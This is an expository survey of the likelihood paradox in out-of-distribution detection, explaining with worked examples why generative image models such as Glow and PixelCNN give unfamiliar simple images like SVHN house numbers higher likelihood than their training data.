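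## Can a perfect density model still miss anomalies?

A perfect density model can still miss anomalies if they fall where normal data also have some density. If the source of the normal data could never produce them, the model would give them a density of zero and catch them all. Researchers disagree about which case applies to pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so they also disagree about whether the likelihood inversion is a fault of density as a score or of the models that estimate it. *Resultant* (2024), a paper on OOD detection, still describes the fundamental reasons for the inversion as unresolved.

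### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the average log-likelihood of each group. Let P be the distribution of the normal data, Q the distribution of the OOD data, with density q, and p the density of the model. Since log p = log q − log(q/p), the average over the OOD data is

E_Q[log p] = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p).

The entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q over data from Q, and it is low when Q is concentrated in a small volume. The divergence KL(Q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p), which grows as the model fits Q less well. The same formula holds for P, and subtracting one from the other gives

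E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P).

Likelihood ranks the two groups correctly on average only if this difference is positive. For a perfect model, KL(P ‖ p) is zero, so the ranking fails whenever the entropy of the normal data exceeds that of the OOD data by more than KL(Q ‖ p).

Suppose each normal example consists of 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, and the model's density is exact. The table compares these examples with OOD data that have half the standard deviation, then swaps the two groups, then moves the centre of the narrower group 48 units away. All figures are in nats (natural-logarithm units).

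| Normal data | OOD data | KL(Q ‖ p) | H(Q) − H(P) | Average advantage of normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5, same centre | 977 | −2,129 | −1,152 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1, same centre | 2,479 | 2,129 | 4,608 |
| Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5, centre 48 units away | 2,129 | −2,129 | 0 |

When the two groups share a centre, a perfect model gives the narrower OOD data a log-likelihood 1,152 nats higher than the normal data. Swapping which group is normal and which is OOD removes the failure, as it does for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Low entropy alone is not enough to cause an inversion, because the narrower group no longer gets the higher likelihood once it is far enough from the centre of the normal data.

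The entropy is roughly the logarithm of the volume that the data fill, and −KL(Q ‖ p) is roughly the logarithm of the probability that the model generates a sample in the volume that the OOD data fill. In the first row, that probability is about e^−977. But the OOD data fill a volume e^2129 times smaller than the normal data do, so the density there is e^1152 times higher.

Averages can hide a lot of variation, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also worked out when an individual OOD input will almost certainly get a higher likelihood than a normal one. If the log-likelihood is on average μ higher for OOD data than for normal data, and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods, this happens with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the first row, μ is 1,152 and σ² is 1,632, which gives at least 99.8%. With a single number per input instead of 3,072, the AUROC would still be about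 0.30, which is worse than chance, so high dimension makes the failure much worse but doesn't cause it.

Nobody can compute the entropy of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, but Glow's results give upper limits, because no model can average fewer bits per dimension on a dataset than the dataset's entropy. On SVHN images, the Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 0.332 fewer bits per dimension than the one trained on CIFAR-10. The divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least that large, or about 1,020 bits per image. As a rough estimate, the CIFAR-10 model would generate something like a house number at most once in 2^1020 attempts, even though it gives house numbers a higher density than photographs.

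For the inversion to occur despite this divergence, the model's misfit on CIFAR-10 and the entropy gap between the datasets must add up to at least 1.407 bits per dimension. How much each contributes is unknown, so these results are consistent with the entropy argument but do not prove it.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the argument by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images to raise their entropy, then scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC was very low at a noise standard deviation of 0.001, but quickly approached 1 above about 0.01. They argue that the loss of image content cannot fully explain this improvement, because reducing images to a single flat colour also destroys their content but makes the inversion worse.

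They also proved that adding noise to OOD data raises a lower bound on the normal data's advantage. The bound omits KL(Q ‖ p), which noise probably also increases, since grainy house numbers look even less like the training photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of entropy from the effect of a worse fit. In the first row of the table, the inversion disappears only when the added noise has a variance of 0.75, which gives the OOD data exactly the same distribution as the normal data.

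### Typical sets

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attribute the inversion to the difference between where density is highest and where most of the probability lies. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the centre, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above its average. But the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r^3071, while the density falls as e^(−r²/2). Their product peaks at a radius of about 55, the square root of 3,072, and nearly all samples lie within about two units of that radius.

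The typical set contains the points whose negative log-density is close to the entropy:

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For the standard normal distribution, this becomes ½ |‖x‖² − 3,072| ≤ ε, which describes the thin shell. The textbook definition concerns long sequences of independent observations, so Nalisnick and colleagues apply it to batches of images, or to one image by treating its dimensions as the sequence.

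On this account, images of house numbers are like the narrow OOD data with the same centre, which lie at a radius of about 28, well inside the shell. If so, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. A test based on this idea worked on several difficult dataset pairs when it scored whole batches. Duarte and colleagues add that, to get a high likelihood, OOD data only need to be near the peak in the low-variance directions, which dominate the likelihood.

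The typical set explains how a model can give an image a high density without generating it. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that targets the high-density regions of diffusion models. It often produced cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, which appeared neither in ordinary samples nor in the training data.

However, the typical set does not explain why house numbers should lie in a high-density region. The typical set also contains many abnormal inputs. A point with a first coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else has almost exactly the typical density, although a standard normal number practically never reaches 55. The OOD data centred 48 units away are typical too. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin, for which every sequence of flips is equally probable, so all sequences are typical,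 including a long run of heads only.

This also happens with images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST did the same for clothing and NotMNIST letters. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate such groups.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021; not the Zhang group that tested PixelCNN) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Take 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of those with the all-heads sequence, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly 75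 heads, gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't justify treating all heads as an anomaly. Doing so requires an assumption about anomalies, such as that they tend to be unusually uniform.

The typical set of a trained model can also differ from that of its training data. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) reports a test of generative adversarial networks, image generators whose likelihoods researchers have to estimate. The training images fell outside the typical set of every network tested, and SVHN images were sometimes closer to it. Nalisnick and colleagues also detected OOD data much better when they estimated the model's entropy from training images instead of the model's own samples, although the two estimates would agree if the model were perfect.

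### Changing the representation

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. A change of units preserves the order of the densities, but a non-linear change can reverse it. Suppose waiting times in hours follow an exponential distribution with density e^(−x). The density is 0.990 at x = 0.01 and 0.050 at x = 3, so the shorter wait looks more normal. If the data are recorded as y = log x instead, the density becomes x · e^(−x), because dx/dy = x. It is then 0.0099 for the shorter wait and 0.149 for the longer one.

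This changes which waits a detector flags, even when it uses the exact true distribution. A detector that accepts the 95% of normal waits with the highest density in hours accepts everything below 2.996 hours, so it flags a wait of 3 hours but accepts one of 0.01 hours. These two decisions are reversed if the detector uses density on the logarithmic scale, because it then accepts waits between about 0.042 and 4.77 hours.

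Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data and capacity should flag the same anomalies after any continuous, invertible change of representation, because such a change preserves all the information. A perfect classifier satisfies this invariance principle. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone encrypts the file, and a classifier with enough data could learn to recognise it.

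A uniformising map shows how badly density can violate the principle. For the waiting times, let u = 1 − e^(−x), the share of waits shorter than x. Then u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and no wait stands out. In several dimensions, the map transforms the first value this way, then the second using its distribution given the first, and so on. Typicality tests fail too, because the negative log-density at every point equals the entropy, which is zero, so every point is perfectly typical.

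Le Lan and Dinh also proved that a map that changes only one coordinate can give each point almost any density. To give x the density s(x), the map stretches that coordinate near x by a factor of p(x)/s(x). The change-of-variables formula divides p(x) by this factor, which leaves s(x). The function s only has to be continuous and stay above some positive number.

Requiring the data to follow a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, some map leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of any two points. It first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a patch so that the two points switch positions, and finally undoes the first step. An encoder can therefore produce codes with a perfect Gaussian distribution and still give an anomaly the same density as a normal input.

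Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with a picture of 15,625 pixels. Most are shades of black, and about one in 1,000 is white. The white pixels occupy a thousandth of the colour volume of the black ones, so their density is about the same. A detector that uses the true density accepts the white pixels, which a person would notice immediately, and flags a dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

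Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, found that an ordinary change of scale greatly altered which events had the lowest estimated density. They used simulated particle collisions, and the inputs included the masses of the two leading jets, which physicists often convert to logarithms. They trained one flow with the original masses and another with their logarithms, then selected the 1% of background events with the lowest density under each flow. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. The true densities are unknown, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in fitting the flows.

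One reply is that the choice of representation expresses prior knowledge about anomalies. Ranking by low density is ideal for anomalies that are spread evenly, but *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stresses that the results depend on the space in which density is measured. Ranking waits by their density in hours amounts to assuming that anomalous waits are spread evenly over hours, while using logarithms amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. An engineer looking for a faulty sensor that fires far too often has good reason to choose logarithms. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a representation can carry such knowledge, but object that users rarely state or justify their choice.

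The invariance principle also rules out any useful detector based only on the distribution of normal data. Suppose a map swaps two points but leaves this distribution unchanged. A detector that uses only the distribution and satisfies the principle must then give both points the same score. Such a map exists for any two points, so the detector must give every input the same score. Under the principle, detection therefore needs some knowledge beyond the distribution, whichever score one uses.

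Changes of representation can't fully explain the failures on images either. Relabelling a discrete value doesn't change its probability, and PixelCNN, which models such probabilities, has the same likelihood inversion as Glow. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, although the choice of categories can have a similar effect.

### Ratios of densities

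Comparing two densities removes the dependence on representation. Let r be a background density, which is a guess about how anomalies are distributed. A map y = f(x) divides both densities by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels:

p_Y(y) / r_Y(y) = [p(x) / |det df/dx|] / [r(x) / |det df/dx|] = p(x) / r(x).

If the background r for the waiting times is an exponential distribution with a mean of two hours, the ratio is 1.99 at 0.01 hours and 0.45 at 3 hours. These values are the same in hours and in logarithms, so the longer wait is more anomalous on either scale. A background concentrated near zero would reverse the order. The ratio still depends on an assumption about anomalies, but r now makes it explicit. Bishop's rule corresponds to a uniform r, and a density that is uniform in hours is not uniform in logarithms.

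Kasieczka and colleagues confirmed this in practice. They trained a classifier to distinguish background events from a mixture of background and signal, which amounts to estimating a density ratio. The classifier performed equally well in every coordinate system they tried, whereas the results of an autoencoder and a flow changed. In a test with artificial data, the autoencoder and the flow both failed when the data were transformed to make the background uniform, and another transformation made them worse than random guessing.

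Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that a ratio also removes the entropy of the OOD data from the average score:

E_Q[log p − log r] = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p).

The likelihood ratio between the model and a background model helps if the model fits the normal data well and the background model fits the out-of-distribution (OOD) data at least about as well as it fits the normal data. Otherwise, the ratio can still rank OOD data as more normal than the normal data.

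### Every detector has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every detector does no better than chance on some OOD distribution. A detector reduces each input to a single score, and many different inputs share the same score. An OOD distribution can therefore shift probability among those inputs without changing the distribution of scores.

For example, suppose the normal data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian distribution and the detector uses its exact density. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs produces anomalous data that lie entirely in two opposite quarters of the plane. This is a different distribution, but the flip leaves each point's distance from the centre, and therefore its density, unchanged. The detector's scores have the same distribution for normal and anomalous data, so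 the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A typicality test does no better, because it also depends only on the density.

This theorem concerns OOD distributions tailored to a particular detector. It doesn't show that such distributions are common, and it can't explain why a flow trained on CIFAR-10 does far worse than chance at detecting SVHN images as anomalies. In practice, it means no one can promise to detect every kind of anomaly, so anyone comparing detectors has to specify which kinds matter.

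### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues blame the trained models for the failures on images. They think the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce an SVHN house number, even in infinitely many samples, though they acknowledge that nobody can test this. If they are right, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero for every SVHN image, and any density a model assigns to these images is an error.

They also argue that overlap between the two datasets would have two implausible consequences: no detector could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could do better than the true density. To demonstrate the second, they treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained another Glow on 40,000 images it generated. The copy fitted new samples worse than the original did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but its AUROC against CelebA faces was higher (0.98 against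 0.96).

Both consequences are more plausible than they sound. In the Gaussian example with a shared centre, both groups can appear anywhere, but their typical distances from the centre, 55 and 28, separate them almost perfectly. A wrong model can outperform the true one only because density is not always the best score, which the entropy and typical-set arguments already imply.

The case for estimation error is stronger because a tiny error can make a model assign higher probability to OOD data than to normal data. Suppose the normal data are spread evenly over a million possible images, and the OOD data over 100 others. A model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability from the normal images to the OOD images, divided evenly among them. Each OOD image now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each normal image. The average log-likelihood of normal data falls only from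 −13.8155 to −13.8156, and the model generates an OOD image about once in 10,000 samples, so it is still an excellent model by the usual measures.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that house numbers are in a similar position, because far fewer arrangements of pixels form smooth textures than form detailed ones. They also trained PixelCNN++ to give OOD images low likelihoods without making it worse on normal data. The normal data therefore do not determine how much density the model gives to house numbers, and ordinary training happens to produce a model that gives them too much.

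Kamkari and colleagues agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably do not overlap, but they reject poor fit as the reason OOD images get high likelihoods, because these images also get higher likelihoods than the model's own samples. A model's density is exactly the density of its own samples, so this result shows that even a perfect density can fail as an anomaly score.

But estimation error could still explain the high density. The model in the million-image example also gives OOD images a higher probability than nearly all of its own samples, purely because of an error. The explanation Kamkari and colleagues prefer likewise involves a model that departs from the true density in a region of very small volume. Their results also provide direct evidence of misfit, because a perfect model would give real and generated images the same distribution of likelihoods, and their models did not.

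### Which arguments depend on overlap?

Two distributions overlap if data from one can fall where the other has positive density. The table shows how much each argument depends on overlap when the model is perfect.

| Argument | Requires overlap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Yes | Without overlap, KL(Q ‖ p) is infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy |
| Typical sets | Yes | OOD data can't lie in a high-density region if their density is zero |
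| Change of representation | Yes, to rank OOD data above normal data | No invertible map can turn a density of zero into a positive one |
| Blind spots of density scores | Yes | The OOD data must have the same densities as normal data |
| Estimation error | No | The model puts density where the true density is zero |

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that, without overlap between in-distribution and OOD data, a perfect model would give OOD data a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh defend the assumption of overlap by noting that even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. However, the noise researchers usually add before training a flow is only as wide as one pixel level, so it doesn't make separate sets of images overlap.

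The true amount of overlap matters less for trained flows. A flow with a normal base distribution gives a positive density to every image it can process, even one that the source of the training data could never produce. The entropy formula therefore applies to such a flow with a finite KL(Q ‖ p). House numbers can lie in a high-density region of the model even if the distribution of real photographs has no density there.

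## Why do trained image models favour simple images?

The arguments so far show that a density can favour house numbers over photographs of animals, but they don't explain why trained models learn such a density. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 could in principle misplace density anywhere in the space of images, but in practice plain, smooth images get the highest likelihoods and random noise gets very low ones. Researchers have traced this to the low variance of the pixels in simple images, how easily a network can predict one pixel from its neighbours, how well the images compress, and the few directions in which they vary.

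### Pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for a condition under which another dataset gets a higher average log-likelihood than the training data. They approximated the log-likelihood near a point x₀ by a quadratic curve:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀).

Here g contains the slopes of log p at x₀ and H its second derivatives, which describe how it curves. Suppose that the training data P and the other data Q have the same mean image, and let x₀ be that image. The slope term then averages to zero for both datasets, and subtracting one average from the other leaves

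E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If log p curves downwards around the mean image, data that stay closer to that image score higher.

The formula becomes simpler for the constant-volume Glow, because its volume term has no curvature. With a standard normal base, Nalisnick and colleagues obtain

E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Σ_c α_c² (V_P,c − V_Q,c),

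where V_P,c and V_Q,c are the variances of colour channel c, summed over all 1,024 positions, and α_c depends on the weights of the 1×1 convolutions. The squares can't be negative, so data with lower variance in every channel should get a higher likelihood, whatever the weights. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the summed variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and only 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN.

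Other results fit this pattern. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour datasets, which would explain why a model trained on it gives higher likelihoods to the CIFAR datasets and the highest of all to SVHN. Averaging five models did not remove the gap, as expected if its sign does not depend on the weights. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the effect of variance directly by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance, and the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images both rose.

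The approximation is reliable only near the mean image, and real photographs are far from it. Judging by CIFAR-10's variances, a pixel value typically lies about 63 grey levels from its mean. The means of the two datasets also differ, by up to almost 38 levels at some positions. A shift of that size would add 0.022 to the average squared distance from x₀ at that position, which is more than the average reduction of 0.011 from SVHN's lower variance.

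Lower variance may also be too weak a cause to explain the likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. Under a model that treats every pixel value as an independent Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, SVHN's lower variance would give it a log-likelihood advantage of about 385 bits per image. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of about 3,300 bits with the ordinary Glow. The convolution weights in their formula could make the predicted gap larger, but the formula alone does not determine its size.

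The claim that the result holds for any weights also depends on treating the covariance matrices as diagonal, as if the pixels in an image were uncorrelated, and on ignoring how the shifts in the coupling layers depend on the input. For example, a constant-volume flow can perfectly fit two neighbouring pixels with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 by subtracting 0.9 times the first pixel from the second and rescaling the result. The formula predicts a higher likelihood for pairs with half the variance but no correlation, but their average log-likelihood is 1.63 lower, because the flow predicts the second pixel badly. Variance around the flow's prediction therefore matters more than variance around the mean image.

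### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain the inversion through the predictions that coupling layers make. A coupling layer computes y_b = x_b · exp(s) + t, which can also be written as

y_b = exp(s) · (x_b − m), with m = −t · exp(−s).

The layer computes m from the copied part of the image, so m acts as a prediction of the hidden part, x_b. A large s increases the volume term, but it also magnifies the prediction error x_b − m, which lowers the base term. An image gets a high likelihood if the errors are small enough for the layer to use a large s.

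A single pixel value with prediction error e contributes s − ½e² · exp(2s) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. If errors have a typical size r, the best choice is s = −log r, so halving r adds log 2, or one bit. Prediction errors about 2.1 times smaller for SVHN's house numbers than for CIFAR-10's photographs would therefore give SVHN its advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension. This estimate treats the whole flow as a single layer, but it suggests that a moderate difference in smoothness could produce the whole gap.

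RealNVP's checkerboard pattern makes hidden pixels easy to predict, because each has visible neighbours. Splitting by channel has a similar effect, since RealNVP and Glow first rearrange the image so that each channel holds a coarser copy of it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST and found that its layers also predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although it had not been trained on digits. The values of s were especially large in the background and in large patches of one colour. A rule such as "a pixel surrounded by black is black" works for clothing, and works better for digits because their images contain more background. In random noise, neighbouring pixels can't be predicted from each other, which explains why noise receives very low likelihoods.

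The codes also retain the appearance of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged a digit's code over 40 samples of the noise added to pixels, and the digit's edges were clearly visible in the average. In another test, they encoded house numbers with a RealNVP trained on CelebA, replaced the part of the code for the central 10 × 10 pixels with random values, and decoded the result. The surroundings stayed almost the same, but a face appeared in the middle. The flow had therefore learned a lot about faces, but it still gave most house numbers a higher likelihood than faces, with an AUROC of 0.063.

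A flow can predict pixels from information passed on by its earlier layers, as well as from neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST in which each layer changes either the top or the bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing could not work out the top of a digit from its bottom half alone. Instead, the first layer mixes information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer recovers it from there. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

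A linear example shows how this works. Let the top half be the number 3 and the bottom half the number 5. The first layer adds ten times the top to the bottom, which becomes 35. The second layer predicts the top as a tenth of 35, or 3.5, which is close to 3 even though the original numbers are unrelated. It subtracts this prediction from the top and multiplies the small error, −0.5, by 10, giving −5 and adding log 10 to the log-likelihood.

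In this example, however, the bottom half is now far too large for a standard normal base, so a third layer has to shrink it, which cancels the gain. This layer adds the −5 to the 35 and divides by 10, which gives 3 and subtracts log 10 from the log-determinant. Overall, the flow has only swapped the two numbers and changed a sign, with no net change in volume. Accurate predictions in one layer therefore don't show that an image gets a high likelihood overall. In a real flow, s varies between images and the gains need not cancel, but pictures of individual layers can't show how much co-adaptation adds to the total.

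### Making prediction harder

If easy prediction causes the inversion, making prediction harder should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three RealNVP models, each with eight coupling layers, that differed only in how they split the image. One used the checkerboard pattern and another alternated between the top and bottom halves. The third used a "cycle mask", which divides the image into quarters and changes each quarter using only the one before it. Information about a quarter has to pass through four layers before it can help predict that quarter.

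They also kept the usual pattern but added a bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t, so that all the information these networks use must pass through l numbers. When l is small, a network cannot copy fine detail from the visible pixels to its prediction.

| Change to RealNVP | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard pattern | Digits higher | House numbers higher |
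| Top and bottom halves | Digits still higher on average, but by less | House numbers still higher on average, but by less |
| Cycle mask | Clothing higher on average | House numbers slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | Clothing higher, clearly so at l = 10 and l = 50 | House numbers slightly higher at every l from 30 to 150 |

For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, tightening the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits but left the likelihood of clothing unchanged, so such detailed predictions were not necessary to fit the training data. With the bottleneck at l = 10, the middle layers no longer predicted the digits accurately, and some of their outputs for a digit looked like items of clothing.

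On CelebA, both changes narrowed the gap, but neither reversed it. Faces and house numbers may share enough smooth shading for even a restricted network to predict both, or the remaining gap may have another cause. Kirichenko and colleagues present these comparisons as histograms, so it is hard to tell how well the modified flows would work as detectors.

### What maximum likelihood leaves open

Kirichenko and colleagues proved that requiring a density to integrate to one is a very weak constraint on the values it gives to unfamiliar images. Raising the density on the training images does mean lowering it elsewhere, but not necessarily on the OOD images. For any bounded density p, finite training set, finite set of OOD images and number c, there is another density that gives each training image exactly the same value as p and each OOD image a value of at least c.

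The proof constructs this density from p. It places a ball around every training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half of the probability. It keeps p inside these balls and sets the density to zero everywhere else, then spreads the freed probability over balls around the OOD images. Shrinking the OOD balls makes the density inside them arbitrarily high. The training set has the same likelihood under both densities, so maximum likelihood cannot distinguish them.

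An ordinary check would expose this construction, because it gives new normal images outside the balls a density of zero. But a useful model could make a milder version of the same error, as in the earlier example with a million possible images, and held-out normal data would hardly reveal it. The training data alone therefore do not determine where a flow puts its excess density. That also depends largely on the network's design and how it learns, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that in coupling flows these favour anything with the local structure of an image.

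Flows can learn to separate the datasets if the training objective requires it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximise the average log-likelihood of one dataset while minimising that of another, down to a floor of −100,000 for colour images and −30,000 for greyscale ones. The flows clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in each pair was treated as normal. This agrees with the earlier result for PixelCNN++.

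However, the flows had learned to reject a particular dataset rather than unfamiliar images in general. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN did the same with CelebA.

### Complexity

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, doubt that the network design is the root cause, because PixelCNN has no coupling layers and shows the same problem. They instead relate likelihood to image complexity. They define an image's complexity C(x) as its file size after lossless JPEG2000 compression, divided by its number of pixel values. A plain wall has low complexity and random noise has high complexity.

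The code that is shortest on average for a given distribution gives each input x a length of about −log p(x), so inputs with short codes have high probability. But this applies to a code designed for that distribution. An ideal code for CIFAR-10 would not need to reserve short codes for images of house numbers. A general-purpose compressor does give them short codes, so the question is why a flow trained on one dataset behaves like a general-purpose compressor.

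Osada and colleagues propose an answer in the form of an inequality. Take an image x with code z, draw other codes z′ from a small region around z, and decode them into images x′. Suppose the flow stretches distances by at most a factor L in this region. A code at least ε away from z must then decode to an image at least ε/L away from x. Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen:

P(‖z′ − z‖ ≥ ε) ≤ (L²/ε²) · E‖x′ − x‖².

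If the decoded images form a round Gaussian cloud, the average squared distance E‖x′ − x‖² increases with the cloud's entropy. The entropy can't exceed the average compressed length of the images, which should all compress about as well as x. The result, in the general form that Osada and colleagues base partly on experiments, is

(ε²/L²) · (1 − P_ε) ≤ K · exp(C(x)),

where K is a constant and P_ε is the share of codes within ε of z. For a simple image, the right-hand side is small, so either P_ε must be close to 1 or L must be large. Osada and colleagues conclude that the codes of simple images are drawn to where the base density is highest, which for a standard normal base is near zero. A larger L also leaves room for a larger volume term. Both parts of the log-likelihood could then rise as complexity falls.

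The inequality only weakly supports this conclusion. P_ε describes how codes are distributed within a small region, not how far that region is from zero. An upper bound on the volume term also does not show that the term is large. The evidence for the account is therefore mainly experimental.

The bias towards simple images is not limited to flows built from coupling layers. Osada and colleagues trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10, including two built from invertible residual networks instead. They tested them on two sets of images of varying complexity. One set was random noise averaged over blocks of different sizes, and the other was CIFAR-10 images simplified by averaging or made more complex by adding noise. In all ten combinations of flow and test set, simpler images had codes closer to zero. For the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term also rose as the images became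 simpler.

In another experiment, they decoded codes within a fixed distance of an image's code in Glow. The average squared change in the image grew in proportion to exp(C(x)), so the same step in code space changed a simple image less than a complex one. In the direction from image to code, the flow therefore stretches space more around simple images, and the volume term measures this stretching. The result fits the large values of s that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in smooth patches.

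SVHN fits this account less well. Under Glow, the codes of CIFAR-10 images lie about 55.4 from zero, the typical distance under the base distribution. The codes of SVHN's house numbers lie at almost the same distance, not closer. Osada and colleagues suggest that the house numbers would lie farther out because they are unfamiliar, but that their simplicity happens to pull them back to 55.4. This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe where the codes would lie without that pull. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise traced SVHN's higher likelihood under the ordinary Glow to the volume term.

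A change of variables casts doubt on Osada and colleagues' conclusion that the root cause of this preference is a peak in the base density that no choice of network can remove. Any flow with a standard normal base can take a fixed final layer that turns each normal value into its percentile. The base distribution is then uniform and has no peak, so the base term is the same for every image and all the differences in likelihood come from the volume term. The likelihood of each image and the training stay exactly the same, so a peak in the base density can't be what makes simple images likely.

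Their results for PixelCNN++ are also hard to use. They report that its likelihood responds to complexity much as the likelihood of flows with a fixed volume term does. But their table gives an AUROC of 0.834 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, and 0.019 the other way round. This is the opposite of what other researchers found for PixelCNN models and of what the complexity account predicts. If the sign of the score was reversed by mistake, the correct values would be 0.166 and 0.981, in line with the other evidence.

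### High density with little probability

None of this explains how a model can give house numbers such a high density and still never generate one. Kamkari and colleagues explain it with the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary near a point. Data that vary in only a few directions can fill a tiny volume, so even a high density there may give very little probability.

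One example is a three-dimensional model that mixes two Gaussian clouds far apart. The cloud of normal data has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller one, ε, in the third, so it resembles a thin sheet. The out-of-distribution (OOD) cloud has a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, so it resembles a needle. In this example, σ = 1, ε = 0.0001, and the OOD cloud has a mixture weight of 0.001.

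The density at the centre of a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud is its weight divided by (2π)^1.5 times the product of its three standard deviations. That product is 0.0001 for the normal cloud and 0.00000001 for the OOD cloud, so the OOD cloud is denser at its centre despite its low weight. The table also includes the case where the needle holds the normal data and the sheet is OOD.

| Cloud | Directions with room to vary | Probability | Density at the centre |
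|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data, sheet | 2 | 0.999 | 634 |
| OOD data, needle | 1 | 0.001 | 6,349 |
| Normal data, needle | 1 | 0.999 | 6,343,000 |
| OOD data, sheet | 2 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

In the first case, the density at the centre of the OOD cloud is ten times that at the centre of the normal cloud, but the model generates an OOD point only once in a thousand samples. A random OOD point has a higher density than a random normal point about 92% of the time, so as a detector this model would have an AUROC of about 0.08, close to the values for flows trained on CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST.

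In the second case, the normal data have ten million times the density of the OOD data. For the sheet to match the needle's density, it would need 10,000 times the needle's probability, and almost all the points the model generated would then be OOD. A model that fits its training data can't do this. Only simple data can therefore get a high density with almost no probability, which explains why the inversion occurs in only one direction.

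More dimensions make the effect much stronger. If the OOD cloud varies in k fewer directions than the normal one, it has the higher density at its centre whenever its weight relative to the normal cloud exceeds (ε/σ)^k. With 100 fewer directions and ε a tenth of σ, a relative weight just above 10^−100 is enough, which is so small that no one would ever see a sample from the OOD cloud.

Kamkari and colleagues also relate dimension to probability without assuming Gaussian clouds. If the model's probability is concentrated along a line through a point, doubling the radius of a small ball around that point roughly doubles the probability inside the ball. For a surface the probability quadruples, and for a region with D free directions it grows by a factor of 2^D. This holds while the ball is wider than the region's thin directions and smaller than its wide ones. A high density at a point amounts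 to little probability if this growth is slow.

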